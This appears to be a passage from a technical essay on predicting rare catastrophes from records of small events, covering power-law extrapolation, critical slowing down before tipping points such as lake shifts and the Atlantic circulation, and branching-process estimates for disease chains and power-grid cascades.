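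Distributions with quite different tails can fit the same small events, so passing a goodness-of-fit test is a weak reason to trust a distribution's predictions about large events, particularly when the record is short.

### How far an extrapolation can go

Even if the power law is exactly right, the record gives only an estimate of its exponent, a. The standard error is about a/√n, where n is the number of events above the minimum size. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

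The chance that an event exceeds r times the minimum size is r^(−a), so an error of δ in the exponent multiplies or divides the prediction by r^δ, which grows the further we extrapolate. If a = 1, the best estimate is that one event in 10,000 exceeds 10,000 times the minimum.

| Events in the record | Standard error of a | Prediction could be off by a factor of | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
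| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 18,000 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 14 | 1 in 740 to 1 in 135,000 |

A thousand small events are enough to usefully estimate the frequency of a large event that would appear only once in ten records of the same length. An estimate based on fifty events would barely help a planner decide whether to prepare.

Real errors are larger, because the formula assumes that the analyst already knows where the power law begins. It gives a standard error of 0.17 for the 59 blackouts and 0.05 for the 521 large fires. Clauset and colleagues, who let the starting point vary, report 0.3 for both. Corral and González account for this by repeating the whole fit on random resamples of the data, which also shows how uncertain the starting point is. Both methods still assume that a power law is the right distribution.

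Extreme-value theory seems to offer a way out, since it does not require anyone to choose the distribution in advance. A theorem of Balkema, de Haan and Pickands concerns the amount y by which events exceed a high level u. For a very broad class of distributions, as u rises, the chance of exceeding u by more than y approaches

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

which statisticians call the generalized Pareto distribution. Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event.

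In its basic form, however, the theorem requires events to be independent draws from a single, unchanging distribution, although extensions allow some dependence between events. The distribution's tail must also be regular enough for the limit to exist. Even then, the formula is exact only in the limit, and the theorem does not specify how high u must be for the formula to be accurate. In the worldwide earthquake record, an analyst who set u at magnitude 6 would mostly be measuring the exponent of 0.655, while one who set it at 7.6 would find about 1.1. If a different mechanism takes over above the largest recorded event, a suitable u would lie where there are no data.

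One extrapolation about terrorism ignores these limits. Clauset and colleagues' record for 1968 to 2006 contains 9,101 attacks, the deadliest of which killed 2,749 people. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimate a = 1.4, with a standard error of 0.2. The extrapolation, which uses data of this kind, gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction within 50 years. Such an attack would have to be almost three million times as deadly as any in the record.

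The figure is very sensitive to the exponent, a. With a = 1.4 and the rate of attacks in Clauset and colleagues' record, it is about 3 in 10 billion. Lowering a by one standard error gives about 2 in 100 million, and raising it by the same amount gives about 5 in a trillion. The exponent also does not seem to be constant. When Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted a similar record period by period, it drifted between about 0.75 and 1.75.

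More precise data on attacks would not make the calculation reliable, because the record consists mostly of bombings and shootings, and no larger version of these could kill everyone. That would take some other means, such as an engineered pathogen, and the number of bombings is almost no evidence of how likely that is. The same record could reasonably support an estimate of how often attacks kill a few hundred people, if the groups and their methods stay similar.

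### Do fewer small fires and outages mean more large ones?

In the Drossel-Schwabl model, fires are larger when they are less frequent. If real forests behave the same way, firefighters who put out every small fire let fuel build up for a large one.

The best-known evidence comes from the shrublands on either side of the California-Mexico border. In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich used satellite images to compare southern California, where firefighters suppress fires, with northern Baja California, where they mostly did not. Similar shares of the land burned in both regions, but southern California had fewer, larger fires. He concluded that suppression had reduced the number of fires without reducing the area burned.

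Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais disputed this in 1999, using Californian fire records going back to 1910. They found that fires had not become larger as suppression expanded, and that large fires did not depend on old vegetation. The disagreement is mainly about what limits a large fire. If it is fuel, small fires create firebreaks and letting some of them burn makes sense. If a hot, dry wind can drive a fire through young shrubs as easily as old ones, small fires offer much less protection. The long record is the stronger evidence about whether suppression changed California's fires, since the two sides of the border differ in more than firefighting. But it concerns shrublands, and the fuel argument is more convincing in dry forests where frequent, mild fires used to clear the undergrowth.

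Suppression can distort the statistics even where it has no effect on fuel. Firefighters succeed most often in mild weather, so a disproportionate share of the fires that escape them start in extreme weather. The record then contains fewer small fires for every large one, and the fitted exponent falls. Even if the number of large fires has not changed, an analyst might take the lower exponent as a sign that they are a growing danger, or the lower total number of fires as a sign of progress.

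*Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) makes the corresponding argument about blackouts, using a model of how utilities behave. In the model, utilities can profitably put more load on a grid that has few blackouts, but they have to upgrade it if it has many. These pressures move the simulated grid towards a critical point, where blackout sizes follow a power law. An upgrade that at first makes blackouts less frequent can eventually make large ones more frequent, because operators can run a more reliable grid closer to its limits.

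The North American record is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Hines and colleagues found that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. We would expect that if growing load used up the benefit of each improvement, but also if the improvements did little. Carreras and colleagues (2004) offer some support, since they found similar long-term correlations in blackouts and a simulated sandpile. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, examined a 19-year record and questioned whether the sandpile is a suitable model. They found that the number of blackouts varied with the season and that long gaps between them were more common than earlier work had reported.

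Hines and colleagues also found more blackouts at peak hours, in late summer and in midwinter, so conditions on the grid change even within a year. To find out whether preventing small outages causes large ones, researchers would need to compare grids that adopted preventive measures with similar grids that did not, and follow both long enough to see several large blackouts. At the rates in the North American record, that could take decades.

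## What do small fluctuations reveal before a bifurcation?

Seismologists can extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones because both are the same kind of event. Near a bifurcation, however, the small events are fluctuations around a steady state, and the large event is the loss of that state. The sizes of the fluctuations reveal very little about the jump that follows when the state is lost. Their timing can sometimes show that a threshold is getting closer, but this method works much better in theory than on real data.

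### A steady state that disappears

The usual model of a sudden jump is the fold bifurcation, which many papers call a saddle-node bifurcation. Its simplest equation, with noise added, is

dx = (r + x²)dt + σdW.

Here x is the state of the system, such as the murkiness of a lake, and r is the control parameter. The first term is the deterministic change in x over a short time dt, and σdW is random noise of strength σ.

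Without noise, and with r = −1, the push is zero at x = −1 and at x = 1. The state at x = −1 is stable because the push returns x to it after a small disturbance. The state at x = 1 is an unstable ridge: x falls back to −1 from just below it and keeps rising from just above it. For any negative r, the stable state is at −√|r| and the ridge is at +√|r|. As r rises, they move towards each other, then merge at r = 0 and vanish. Above r = 0, the push is upward everywhere. In the two-state lake, r stands for phosphorus and r = 0 is the threshold.

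Noise makes x jitter around the stable state, and occasionally carries it over the ridge while r is still negative. When the noise is weak, the variance of the jitter (the average squared distance from its mean) is about σ²/(4√|r|). Escapes over the ridge happen at a rate of about

(√|r|/π) exp(−8|r|^1.5/(3σ²)).

The variance formula comes from a balance between the noise, which spreads x out, and the pull towards the stable state, which is roughly proportional to distance when x is close by. The escape rate depends exponentially on how high the ridge is compared with the noise, so a modest change in r can have an enormous effect. With σ = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

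| r | Distance to the ridge | Variance | Average wait for an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 0.063 | 135,000 |
| −0.75 | 1.73 | 0.072 | 3,700 |
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 0.088 | 190 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the variance rises by about 41% and the escape rate rises about 700-fold. Both formulas are approximations that get less accurate as the ridge gets lower, but an exact calculation of the average waits still gives a ratio of about 650.

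### What the sizes of fluctuations leave out

At r = −1 the fluctuations very nearly follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The ridge is eight standard deviations away. Extrapolating the bell curve that far, as seismologists extend the Gutenberg-Richter line, would underestimate how often x reaches the ridge by a factor of around a billion. Extrapolating this way assumes that the pull towards the stable state keeps growing with distance, but in the fold it weakens beyond the halfway point and is zero at the ridge.

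An observer who knew that the equation held exactly could do much better, because the variance and the speed of recovery together determine r and σ, which determine the escape rate. The estimate would still be sensitive to measurement error. At r = −1, measuring the speed of recovery 10% too low would make the estimated escape rate about seven times too high. The fluctuations are also poor evidence for the equation itself, since almost any stable system fluctuates in this way when the disturbances are small.

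Even the exact equation doesn't give the size of the jump. In the equation, x goes to infinity once it passes the ridge, but in a real system something eventually stops it. Suppose that one system settles at x = 3 and another at x = 300, and that both follow the equation until they cross the ridge. Their records before the jump would be statistically identical, and wouldn't show whether the jump was reversible. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, assumes an extreme case of this in a toy model of AI, where the loss is zero until the system crosses the threshold.

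An exception is flickering, the ecologists' term for when noise carries a system into the other state and back before the threshold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a lake whose sediments recorded swings between clear and murky water for years before it stayed murky. Those swings provided data on the murky state, but they were already large events, and a record of small fluctuations around the clear state would not have included them.

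### Slower recovery as a warning

*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) argues that observers can diagnose some extreme events in advance because a bifurcation is nearby, whereas Bak saw almost no hope of predicting particular large events. The main reply to the argument about sizes is similarly that a system near a fold recovers more slowly from each disturbance, which an observer can measure without knowing anything about the state beyond the fold.

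In the fold equation, a small displacement shrinks at a rate of 2√|r|. It takes half a time unit to fall to about a third of its original size when r = −1, 0.7 units when r = −0.5, and 5 units when r = −0.01. This is critical slowing down. It has two statistical signs:

- The variance rises, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded and their effects add up.
- The autocorrelation rises, meaning that each measurement is more like the one before. For readings half a time unit apart, the correlation is 0.37 at r = −1 and 0.49 at r = −0.5.

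It helps to measure both variance and autocorrelation. If the noise became 19% stronger while r stayed the same, the variance would also rise by 41%, but the autocorrelation would not change. Autocorrelation, however, also rises when the disturbances last longer, for instance because spells of bad weather have lengthened.

Detecting either sign takes time. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) derives how long a record must be to distinguish a raised variance from a normal one with a chosen confidence. By its formula, distinguishing the top row of the table from the bottom row with 95% confidence takes about 160 time units of data from each. At r = −0.5 the average wait for an escape is only about 190 time units, so noise would more likely than not carry the system over the ridge before the observer had collected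 enough data.

Halving the noise would lengthen the average wait to about 16 million units without shortening the 160 units. Slowing down is therefore most useful when the noise is weak and the control parameter changes slowly. If the noise is strong, the system may jump while r is still well below zero, and if r changes quickly, the system may pass the threshold before anyone has enough data.

Early evidence from past climates looked promising. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, a 2010 paper on the method, describes one such test on sediment cores from the tropical Pacific. The analysis gave an excellent prediction of when the Earth changed from a greenhouse climate to one with ice sheets, about 34 million years ago. But the researchers already knew that the record ended in a shift. Such a test can show that slowing preceded a known shift, but not how often the same trend appears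 when no shift follows.

### An experiment on a whole lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) avoided that problem by causing a shift in one lake and watching a nearby lake where they caused none. Small fish dominated the first lake and ate the zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The researchers expected that adding largemouth bass, which eat small fish, would gradually reorganize the whole food web. Bass already dominated the food web in the second lake.

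The first lake started with 39 adult bass. The team added 12 in the summer of 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009, when the bass also produced about 1,300 young. The team counted fish and plankton in both lakes through three summers, while floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. The team calculated the warning signs from the daily chlorophyll readings of the preceding 28 days.

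The signs appeared only in the lake with the added bass. For most of 2009 and early 2010, chlorophyll varied much more there than in the other lake. Its rate of recovery from small disturbances was close to zero for several weeks in the summer of 2009 and again in 2010, and its autocorrelation was close to one. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll. The signs had therefore appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

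This is good evidence that the signs can occur in a real ecosystem. Weather is an unlikely explanation, because both lakes had the same weather. The experiment is weaker evidence that the signs give warning early enough to be useful. Carpenter and colleagues report that the shift was already under way when the signs appeared, and they did not test whether anyone could still have stopped it. They also chose conditions that favoured detection, with a slow change, frequent measurements and a lake for comparison.

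It is also uncertain whether the lake passed through a fold. Carpenter and colleagues found statistical evidence of a nonlinear change but do not know the mechanism. They had predicted that more grazing would set off cycles in zooplankton and algae numbers, and such cycles could raise the variance of chlorophyll without any loss of stability. The near-zero recovery rates favour critical slowing down over cycles, but data from one manipulated lake cannot fully separate the two explanations.

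### Missed alarms and false alarms

To find out how often the warning signs mislead, one needs many records of systems that are approaching a threshold and many of systems that are not. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, generated them by computer. They started from three records:

- 40 measurements of a simulated population that collapses as its environment becomes more toxic
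- 16 measurements of water fleas in a laboratory tank, where experimenters were driving the population towards a crash
- 121 measurements from Antarctic ice that cover the approach to a glaciation

They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system moving steadily towards a fold. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked whether they could tell the two sets apart by a rising trend in variance. They also tried a likelihood method, which compares how well the two models fit each record.

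| Record | Crashes caught by variance, with 5% false alarms | Crashes caught by likelihood, with 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, when catching 90% of crashes | False alarms from likelihood, when catching 90% of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the glaciation, variance was hardly better than picking records at random. It did best on the simulated population, but even that result would leave a manager with either many missed collapses or many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 200 monitored populations are heading for a collapse. At a false alarm rate of 5%, variance would flag 5 of those 20 and 9 of the 180 healthy populations. Catching 18 of the 20 would mean false alarms for about 88 healthy populations.

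The likelihood method did much better overall, so looking only for rising variance discards much of the information in a record. However, the artificial crashes came from the same fold model that the likelihood method assumes, which Boettiger and Hastings describe as a best case for both methods. A perfect score on artificial glaciations is therefore not evidence that the method would recognize a real one that happened through a different mechanism.

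Trends can also arise by chance. In one simulation of a stable system, autocorrelation rose quite consistently, scoring 0.7 on a scale where 1 means that it never fell. Recovery also slows before some bifurcations that don't cause a jump, such as the threshold above which outbreaks can sustain themselves, so even a correct measurement of slowing need not mean that a disaster is coming.

More recent tests on real lakes have also been discouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes, treating each lake's plant and animal plankton separately. Only 4 of these 18 records met the researchers' criteria for a critical transition (their term for a jump through a fold). Most warning signs did no better than chance, even though the researchers prepared the data in whatever way gave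 the most correct predictions for lakes that did change. Combining records from several kinds of plankton helped a little, but a machine-learning model trained to recognize approaching transitions performed poorly.

If a lake changes without passing through a fold, the absence of slowing does not contradict the theory, but anyone who relied on slowing as a warning still gets none. If the lake does pass through a fold, the record may be too short or too noisy to show the slowing. Changes without a fold may be common. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that most studies of ecological thresholds rely on models rather than data, and cites a large meta-analysis that could rarely detect threshold responses.

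### Jumps without slowing

Some jumps give no warning of this kind even in theory. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three kinds of tipping, the general term for a sudden move away from a steady state:

- Bifurcation-induced tipping happens when a changing control parameter destroys the steady state or makes it unstable.
- Noise-induced tipping happens when random disturbances carry the system out of a state that is still stable.
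- Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change so fast that the system cannot keep up with its own moving steady state.

The bottom row of the earlier table is an example of noise-induced tipping. If r stays at −0.5, escapes happen about once every 190 time units. An escape happens when an unusual run of disturbances pushes the system in the same direction. The system's stability is not changing, so the variance and autocorrelation have no trend before an escape, and nobody can predict from one system's record when it will escape.

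Rate-induced tipping is less intuitive, but a small change to the fold equation is enough to produce it. Leave r at −1 and remove the noise, but let both the stable state and the ridge slide downwards at a constant speed v. The equation becomes

dx/dt = r + (x + vt)².

To follow the system relative to its moving steady state, define y = x + vt. Then

dy/dt = r + v + y².

This is the original fold with r + v in place of r. If v is 0.5, x lags behind the moving stable state but keeps pace with it. If v is greater than 1, x falls behind the ridge and never returns. The speed alone causes this, since the distance between the stable state and the ridge is always 2, and the stable state would be exactly as stable as before if the sliding stopped at any moment.

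Measuring fluctuations before the sliding began would give information about r, which never changes, but not about v. Slowing down might still provide a warning if the speed increased gradually, since r + v would then move towards zero. Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work in such cases, where a moving frame of reference turns the problem into an ordinary bifurcation. They don't expect this in general, because a brief burst of rapid change may end before a trend develops.

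They also produce all three kinds of tipping in one simple climate model, in which ice reflects sunlight and so cools the planet further. Gradually dimming the sunlight removes the warm state, and random disturbances can knock the planet out of it without any dimming. In the third case, the sunlight is constant and there is no noise, but the parameters for reflectivity move smoothly from one setting to another. The temperature returns to its steady state when they move at a rate of 0.18 a year but not at 0.19, although the model starts and ends with the same settings in both runs.

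### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. It also carries salt, which makes the northern water dense enough to sink and so helps keep the circulation going. Meltwater and rain dilute the salt. In many climate models, the circulation therefore collapses when the supply of fresh water passes a threshold.

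Continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in a region of the North Atlantic that climate models link to the circulation's strength. They subtracted twice the global average warming to remove the direct effect of climate change. In 50-year windows, both variance and autocorrelation rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there.

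They then fitted the fold equation to the record, assuming that the control parameter had been moving towards the threshold at a constant speed. In the preprint of their paper, they estimate that it will reach the threshold around 2057 if emissions continue as usual, with a 95% confidence interval from 2034 to 2128.

Their own analysis leaves only a narrow period for a warning. With their fitted values and a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable about 47 years before the threshold. The average wait for a noise-induced collapse drops below 50 years about 16 years before the threshold. They say the conditions for early warning are only marginally met. The whole record is also long enough for only three non-overlapping windows.

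The confidence interval covers uncertainty within the fitted model, not the chance that the model is wrong. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that several simple models of the circulation lose stability through a different bifurcation. As they approach it, the recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance, not to its square root. This changes the predicted date. Suppose the recovery rate has halved over 60 years while the control parameter moved at a constant speed. The square-root rule implies that three-quarters of the distance is gone and 20 years remain, while the proportional rule implies that half is gone and 60 years remain.

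Researchers also dispute what the temperature record measures. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) challenges one of its premises, that the circulation has weakened. In the fold equation, the stable state moves toward the fold as the threshold approaches. Between r = −1 and r = −0.5, it covers nearly 30% of its original distance from the fold. If the circulation has not weakened, it has probably not moved far along a path like this, and the rising variance in the temperature record may come from something else.

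Even a real loss of stability could lead to more than one outcome. Lohmann describes a model with two northern regions where water sinks. The sinking can stop in one and continue in the other, so the circulation partly collapses. Slowing down doesn't show which state will follow unless researchers already know which fluctuations lead to which state. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) addresses this problem.

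The rate of change may also matter. Greenhouse gas concentrations are changing quickly compared with the deep ocean, and some ocean and climate models have shown rate-induced collapses. A forecast that assumes a slow approach to a fold could therefore be too optimistic, because the circulation might collapse before reaching the threshold.

The signs in the temperature record justify taking the risk seriously and measuring the circulation better, but they are a weak basis for predicting the decade of a collapse. Seismologists can check a predicted rate against later earthquakes, but Lohmann notes that there is no comparable series of human-caused climate collapses on which to test these methods.

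## What do small outbreaks reveal when each event can trigger more?

A disease that spreads poorly between people causes many small outbreaks and no epidemics. Like the two-state lake, it has a threshold, because an epidemic would become possible if each case infected a few more people on average. Fluctuations in the lake reveal little about the murky state, but small outbreaks and epidemics both come from one person infecting others. The sizes of small outbreaks can therefore show how far away the threshold is.

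### From the size of cascades to R

The usual model is a branching process, in which each event independently triggers a random number of further events. The reproduction number R is the average number that one event triggers directly. A cascade is an initial event and all the events it triggers, directly or indirectly.

The initial event triggers R others on average, those trigger R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of a cascade is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). An observer can therefore estimate R from the average size of cascades, even if the record contains no very large ones. An average of two events implies that R is 0.5, and an average of ten implies that it is 0.9. If R is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of people to infect or parts to break, so the threshold is at R = 1.

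To calculate how often large cascades occur, we also need to know how much the number of triggered events varies. The simplest assumption is a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable when each event has a small, independent chance of triggering each of many others. The relative frequency of cascades with n events is then

P(n) = e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

For large n, this is approximately proportional to n^(−3/2) e^(−n/c), where c = 1/(R − 1 − ln R). Cascade sizes therefore follow a power law with a = 1/2 up to a cutoff of about c, above which their probability falls exponentially.

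| R | Average size | Cascades that stop at one event | Cascades of 100 or more events | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | about 2 in 100 billion | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% | 187 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% | 20,000 |

Near the threshold, even a small error in R makes a large difference to the estimate of how large cascades can get. The standard error of the estimate of R is about √(R(1 − R)/K), where K is the number of cascades. With 100 cascades and R = 0.9, it is 0.03. Two standard errors either way gives a range from 0.84 to 0.96, over which the cutoff in cascade size rises from 70 to about 1,200.

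Most cascades can stay small even when R is above 1. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* gives the chance q that an outbreak dies out as the smallest solution of an equation that depends on how many people each case infects. In the Poisson case the equation is q = e^(R(q − 1)), which gives q = 0.82 at R = 1.1, so a single event has about an 18% chance of starting unlimited growth. The other 82% of cascades have the same distribution of sizes as cascades at R = 0.91, so someone who saw only a few of them could easily conclude that the system was safe. A longer record would correct this, because the chance that 20 cascades in a row die out at R = 1.1 is about 2%.

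### Short chains of infection

Between 1980 and 1984, surveillance teams in the Democratic Republic of Congo recorded 125 clusters of monkeypox, now called mpox. People mostly caught the disease from animals, then sometimes passed it to each other. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) used the sizes of these clusters to estimate R at 0.30, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.40.

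In many diseases a few people infect many others while most infect nobody, so they did not assume a Poisson distribution. Their model has a second parameter, k, which is lower when infectiousness varies more, and they estimated it at 0.36. With these values, about 80% of cases infect nobody, compared with 74% under a Poisson distribution.

Tracing who infected whom gave the same R and the same confidence interval as counting the cases in each chain. The two methods always give the same best estimate of R in the model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But health workers can track R from these counts alone, which takes much less work than tracing contacts.

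Chain sizes can also show why a disease has become more common, which total case counts cannot. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith cite reports that monkeypox had become 20 times more common since the eradication of smallpox. Either more people were catching it from animals, or R had risen. If R alone were responsible, it would have had to rise from 0.30 to about 0.97, and the average chain would have grown from 1.4 cases to nearly 29, a change that anyone investigating outbreaks would notice.

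The method can also show when a single chain is suspiciously large. With the values from the 1980s, there is a 95% chance that the largest of 100 chains has fewer than 17 cases, and a 99.9% chance that it has fewer than 31. With a model that has less variation between people, these limits are 10 and 16, so health workers who used that model would raise many false alarms.

Variation in how many others each person infects also makes it harder to rule out an R above 1. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* simulated outbreaks of a hantavirus that can spread between people. Even with R at 2.12 and nobody isolating, more than 70% of outbreaks that began with one case died out within 120 days. In the Poisson case, only about 17% would ever die out. For a disease with R = 1.1 and as much variation as monkeypox, each introduction has about a 5% chance of starting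 an epidemic, so it would take about 60 introductions without an epidemic, rather than 20, to be fairly confident that R was lower.

The estimate also depends on which cases investigators find. If they miss cases at random, chains look shorter than they are and the estimate of R is too low. If they find one case and then search thoroughly around it, they tend to find the large chains and miss many single cases, which makes the estimate too high. In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations, the results were fairly reliable when investigators found at least 80% of cases.

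Treating two separate infections from animals as one chain raises the estimate of R. *Estimates of epidemiological parameters for H5N1 influenza in humans* applied the method to recent bird flu cases in the United States, but had to assume a source for the people whose exposure was unknown.

### Power lines that fail one after another

Large blackouts are too rare to show clearly how heavy the tail of their size distribution is, but single transmission lines fail often, usually without cutting off anyone's power. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, analysed 10,942 automatic outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. They started a new cascade when an outage came at least an hour after the previous outage. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new generation.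 This gave 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped after one generation.

Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, applied the same rule to a network of about 200 lines. Over nine years, the network had 226 cascades with a total of 396 outages, of which 296 were initial outages. The other 100 followed from earlier outages, so R is 100/396, or about 0.25.

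One year of data, about 25 cascades, gives an estimate of R with a standard error of 0.14. This estimate is not very precise, but Ren and Dobson found that it predicted the frequency of cascades with more than five outages better than nine years of counting those cascades directly, provided that engineers already knew how many lines tend to fail at the start. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation*, similarly found that 50 cascades were enough to estimate R with a standard error below 0.06, while direct counting needed 10 to 100 times as many cascades to estimate the frequency of moderate and large ones equally well.

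The method needs less data because it uses every outage to estimate R, whereas counting large cascades directly uses only the large ones. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculate that it takes 11 occurrences to estimate the probability of a rare event within a factor of two, with 95% confidence. For an event that happens once a decade, that means waiting about a century. But the saving depends on the branching process describing both small and large cascades well. If it doesn't, more data will make the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

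It is also unclear how often one outage causes the next. The timing rule counts two lines as part of one cascade if separate lightning strikes hit them within an hour. In the 14-year record, 23% of the steps from one generation to the next involved the same line failing again, and half covered more than 100 miles of the network. Ren and Dobson say the model is only meant to match the number of outages in each generation. That is enough for a forecast, but an engineer who wants to stop cascades needs to know whether to protect lines from each other or from the weather.

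### R can change after the record ends

The estimate describes R during the recorded period. The threshold matters mostly because R may cross it later, and past cascades do not show whether it will.

Suppose a person with measles would infect 15 others in a population without immunity, and vaccination fully protects 95% of people. R is then 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, and outbreaks average four cases. If coverage falls to 93%, R rises to 1.05, and a large epidemic becomes possible. The earlier outbreaks would have given a correct estimate of 0.75 but no sign of the fall in coverage. Vaccination records would have shown it directly, just as phosphorus readings reveal more than water clarity does about a lake nearing a threshold.

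Power grids can be similarly sensitive to load. In one of the networks that Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki simulated, R rose from 0.26 to 0.47 when the average load increased by 5%, and to 0.65 when it increased by 25%. With the 25% increase, the branching process also fitted the simulated cascades poorly, so the method was least reliable at the highest load.

The early coronavirus pandemic shows that an estimate of R from one place may not apply elsewhere. *Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* grouped 135 cases in the Chinese city of Tianjin into 43 chains and estimated that R averaged 0.67 over the period up to 26 February 2020. This was good evidence that the outbreak in Tianjin would die out, but the same virus was about to spread around the world through populations that behaved differently.

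R can also fall again. *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence* estimated R for mpox in Los Angeles after the 2022 epidemic, using 64 clusters of genetically related cases from 2023 and 2024. The estimate was below 1, and new introductions from elsewhere kept the disease going.

One response is to re-estimate R regularly and look for a trend. This works better when each period has more cascades. On Ren and Dobson's network, a year of data gives a standard error of 0.14, so a rise in R from 0.25 to 0.5 between two years would be hard to distinguish from chance. Halving the error takes four times as many cascades, which requires a larger network or more years of data, and R may change again in those years.

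### R can rise as a cascade grows

So far, we have assumed that R is the same for the first event in a cascade and the hundredth. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, found that this assumption was badly wrong for a North American utility with 8,864 outages in ten years. Initial outages led to an average of 0.18 outages each in the next stage. Those led to an average of 0.38 each, and the average kept rising until it levelled off at roughly 0.75. The average across all stages was only 0.29 because most outages happened in the early stages.

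An analyst who assumed that R was 0.29 throughout would make these predictions from the 6,254 initial outages:

| Stage after the initial outages | Outages predicted with R = 0.29 | Outages recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,814 | 1,143 |
| 3 | 153 | 227 |
| 5 | 13 | 95 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 31 |

The predictions are too high for the first stage and about a thousand times too low for the tenth. The longest cascade in the record had 110 stages.

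The rise has two plausible explanations. Each outage may weaken the grid, because the remaining lines have to carry more power. Or cascades may differ from the start. If R is high in storms and low in calm weather, most cascades that reach the tenth stage will have begun in storms, so the average R will rise with each stage even if R never changes within any one cascade.

Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line*, estimated that 3.7% of cascades during storms reach ten or more generations, compared with 0.4% at other times. But the fitted distribution for calm weather also implies that a cascade becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted, so storms explain only part of this pattern. Other differences between cascades could account for the rest, and outage timing alone cannot show how much is due to a weakened grid.

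Researchers can allow for a rising R if the record contains enough long cascades. Dobson and Carreras estimated R separately for the first four stages and assumed 0.75 after that. Their model matched the recorded distribution well, but they checked it against the same data they had used to build it, which is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. In a later paper, Dobson fits the number of generations directly and finds that the chance that a cascade continues rises from about 17% after the first generation to 38% after the second and 82% after the tenth. He calculates that 1,000 cascades, which the utility he studied had in about two years, would be enough to estimate the chance of ten or more generations within a factor of 1.5.

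Neither approach works for cascades larger than any in the record. Suppose that each event triggers 0.5 others on average until a cascade has 20 events, and 1.5 after that. This might happen if an outbreak overwhelmed the hospitals that were isolating patients, or if a population of AI agents grew faster the larger it became. Only about one cascade in 1,200 would reach 20 events, but most of those would then grow without limit. A record of 500 cascades would probably include none that reached 20 events. The estimate of R from that record would be about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.02, and cascades of 100 events would seem practically impossible.

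R can also fall as a cascade grows, which makes large cascades less likely than we would predict from small ones. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's models all predicted more long chains of monkeypox than the surveillance teams had found. The two researchers suggest that the virus may have run out of susceptible people within a household, although the data were too sparse to settle the question.

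## Can one system produce both a power law and a separate class of catastrophe?

A cascade that takes off once it reaches 20 events is an example of what Sornette calls a dragon-king. Dragon-kings arise from a different mechanism than smaller events do, and they are larger or more frequent than the distribution of smaller events implies. "King" refers to monarchs whose fortunes lie far above the power law that fits their subjects' wealth, and "dragon" refers to an animal of a different kind.

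Bak held that a great earthquake starts as a small one and does not stop. Sornette argues that some disasters involve an amplifying process that is inactive in smaller events and may leave signs in advance.

His clearest example is a piece of material under constant load. Tiny cracks release energy in bursts whose sizes follow a power law. When the piece finally breaks, it releases many times more energy than the largest earlier burst.

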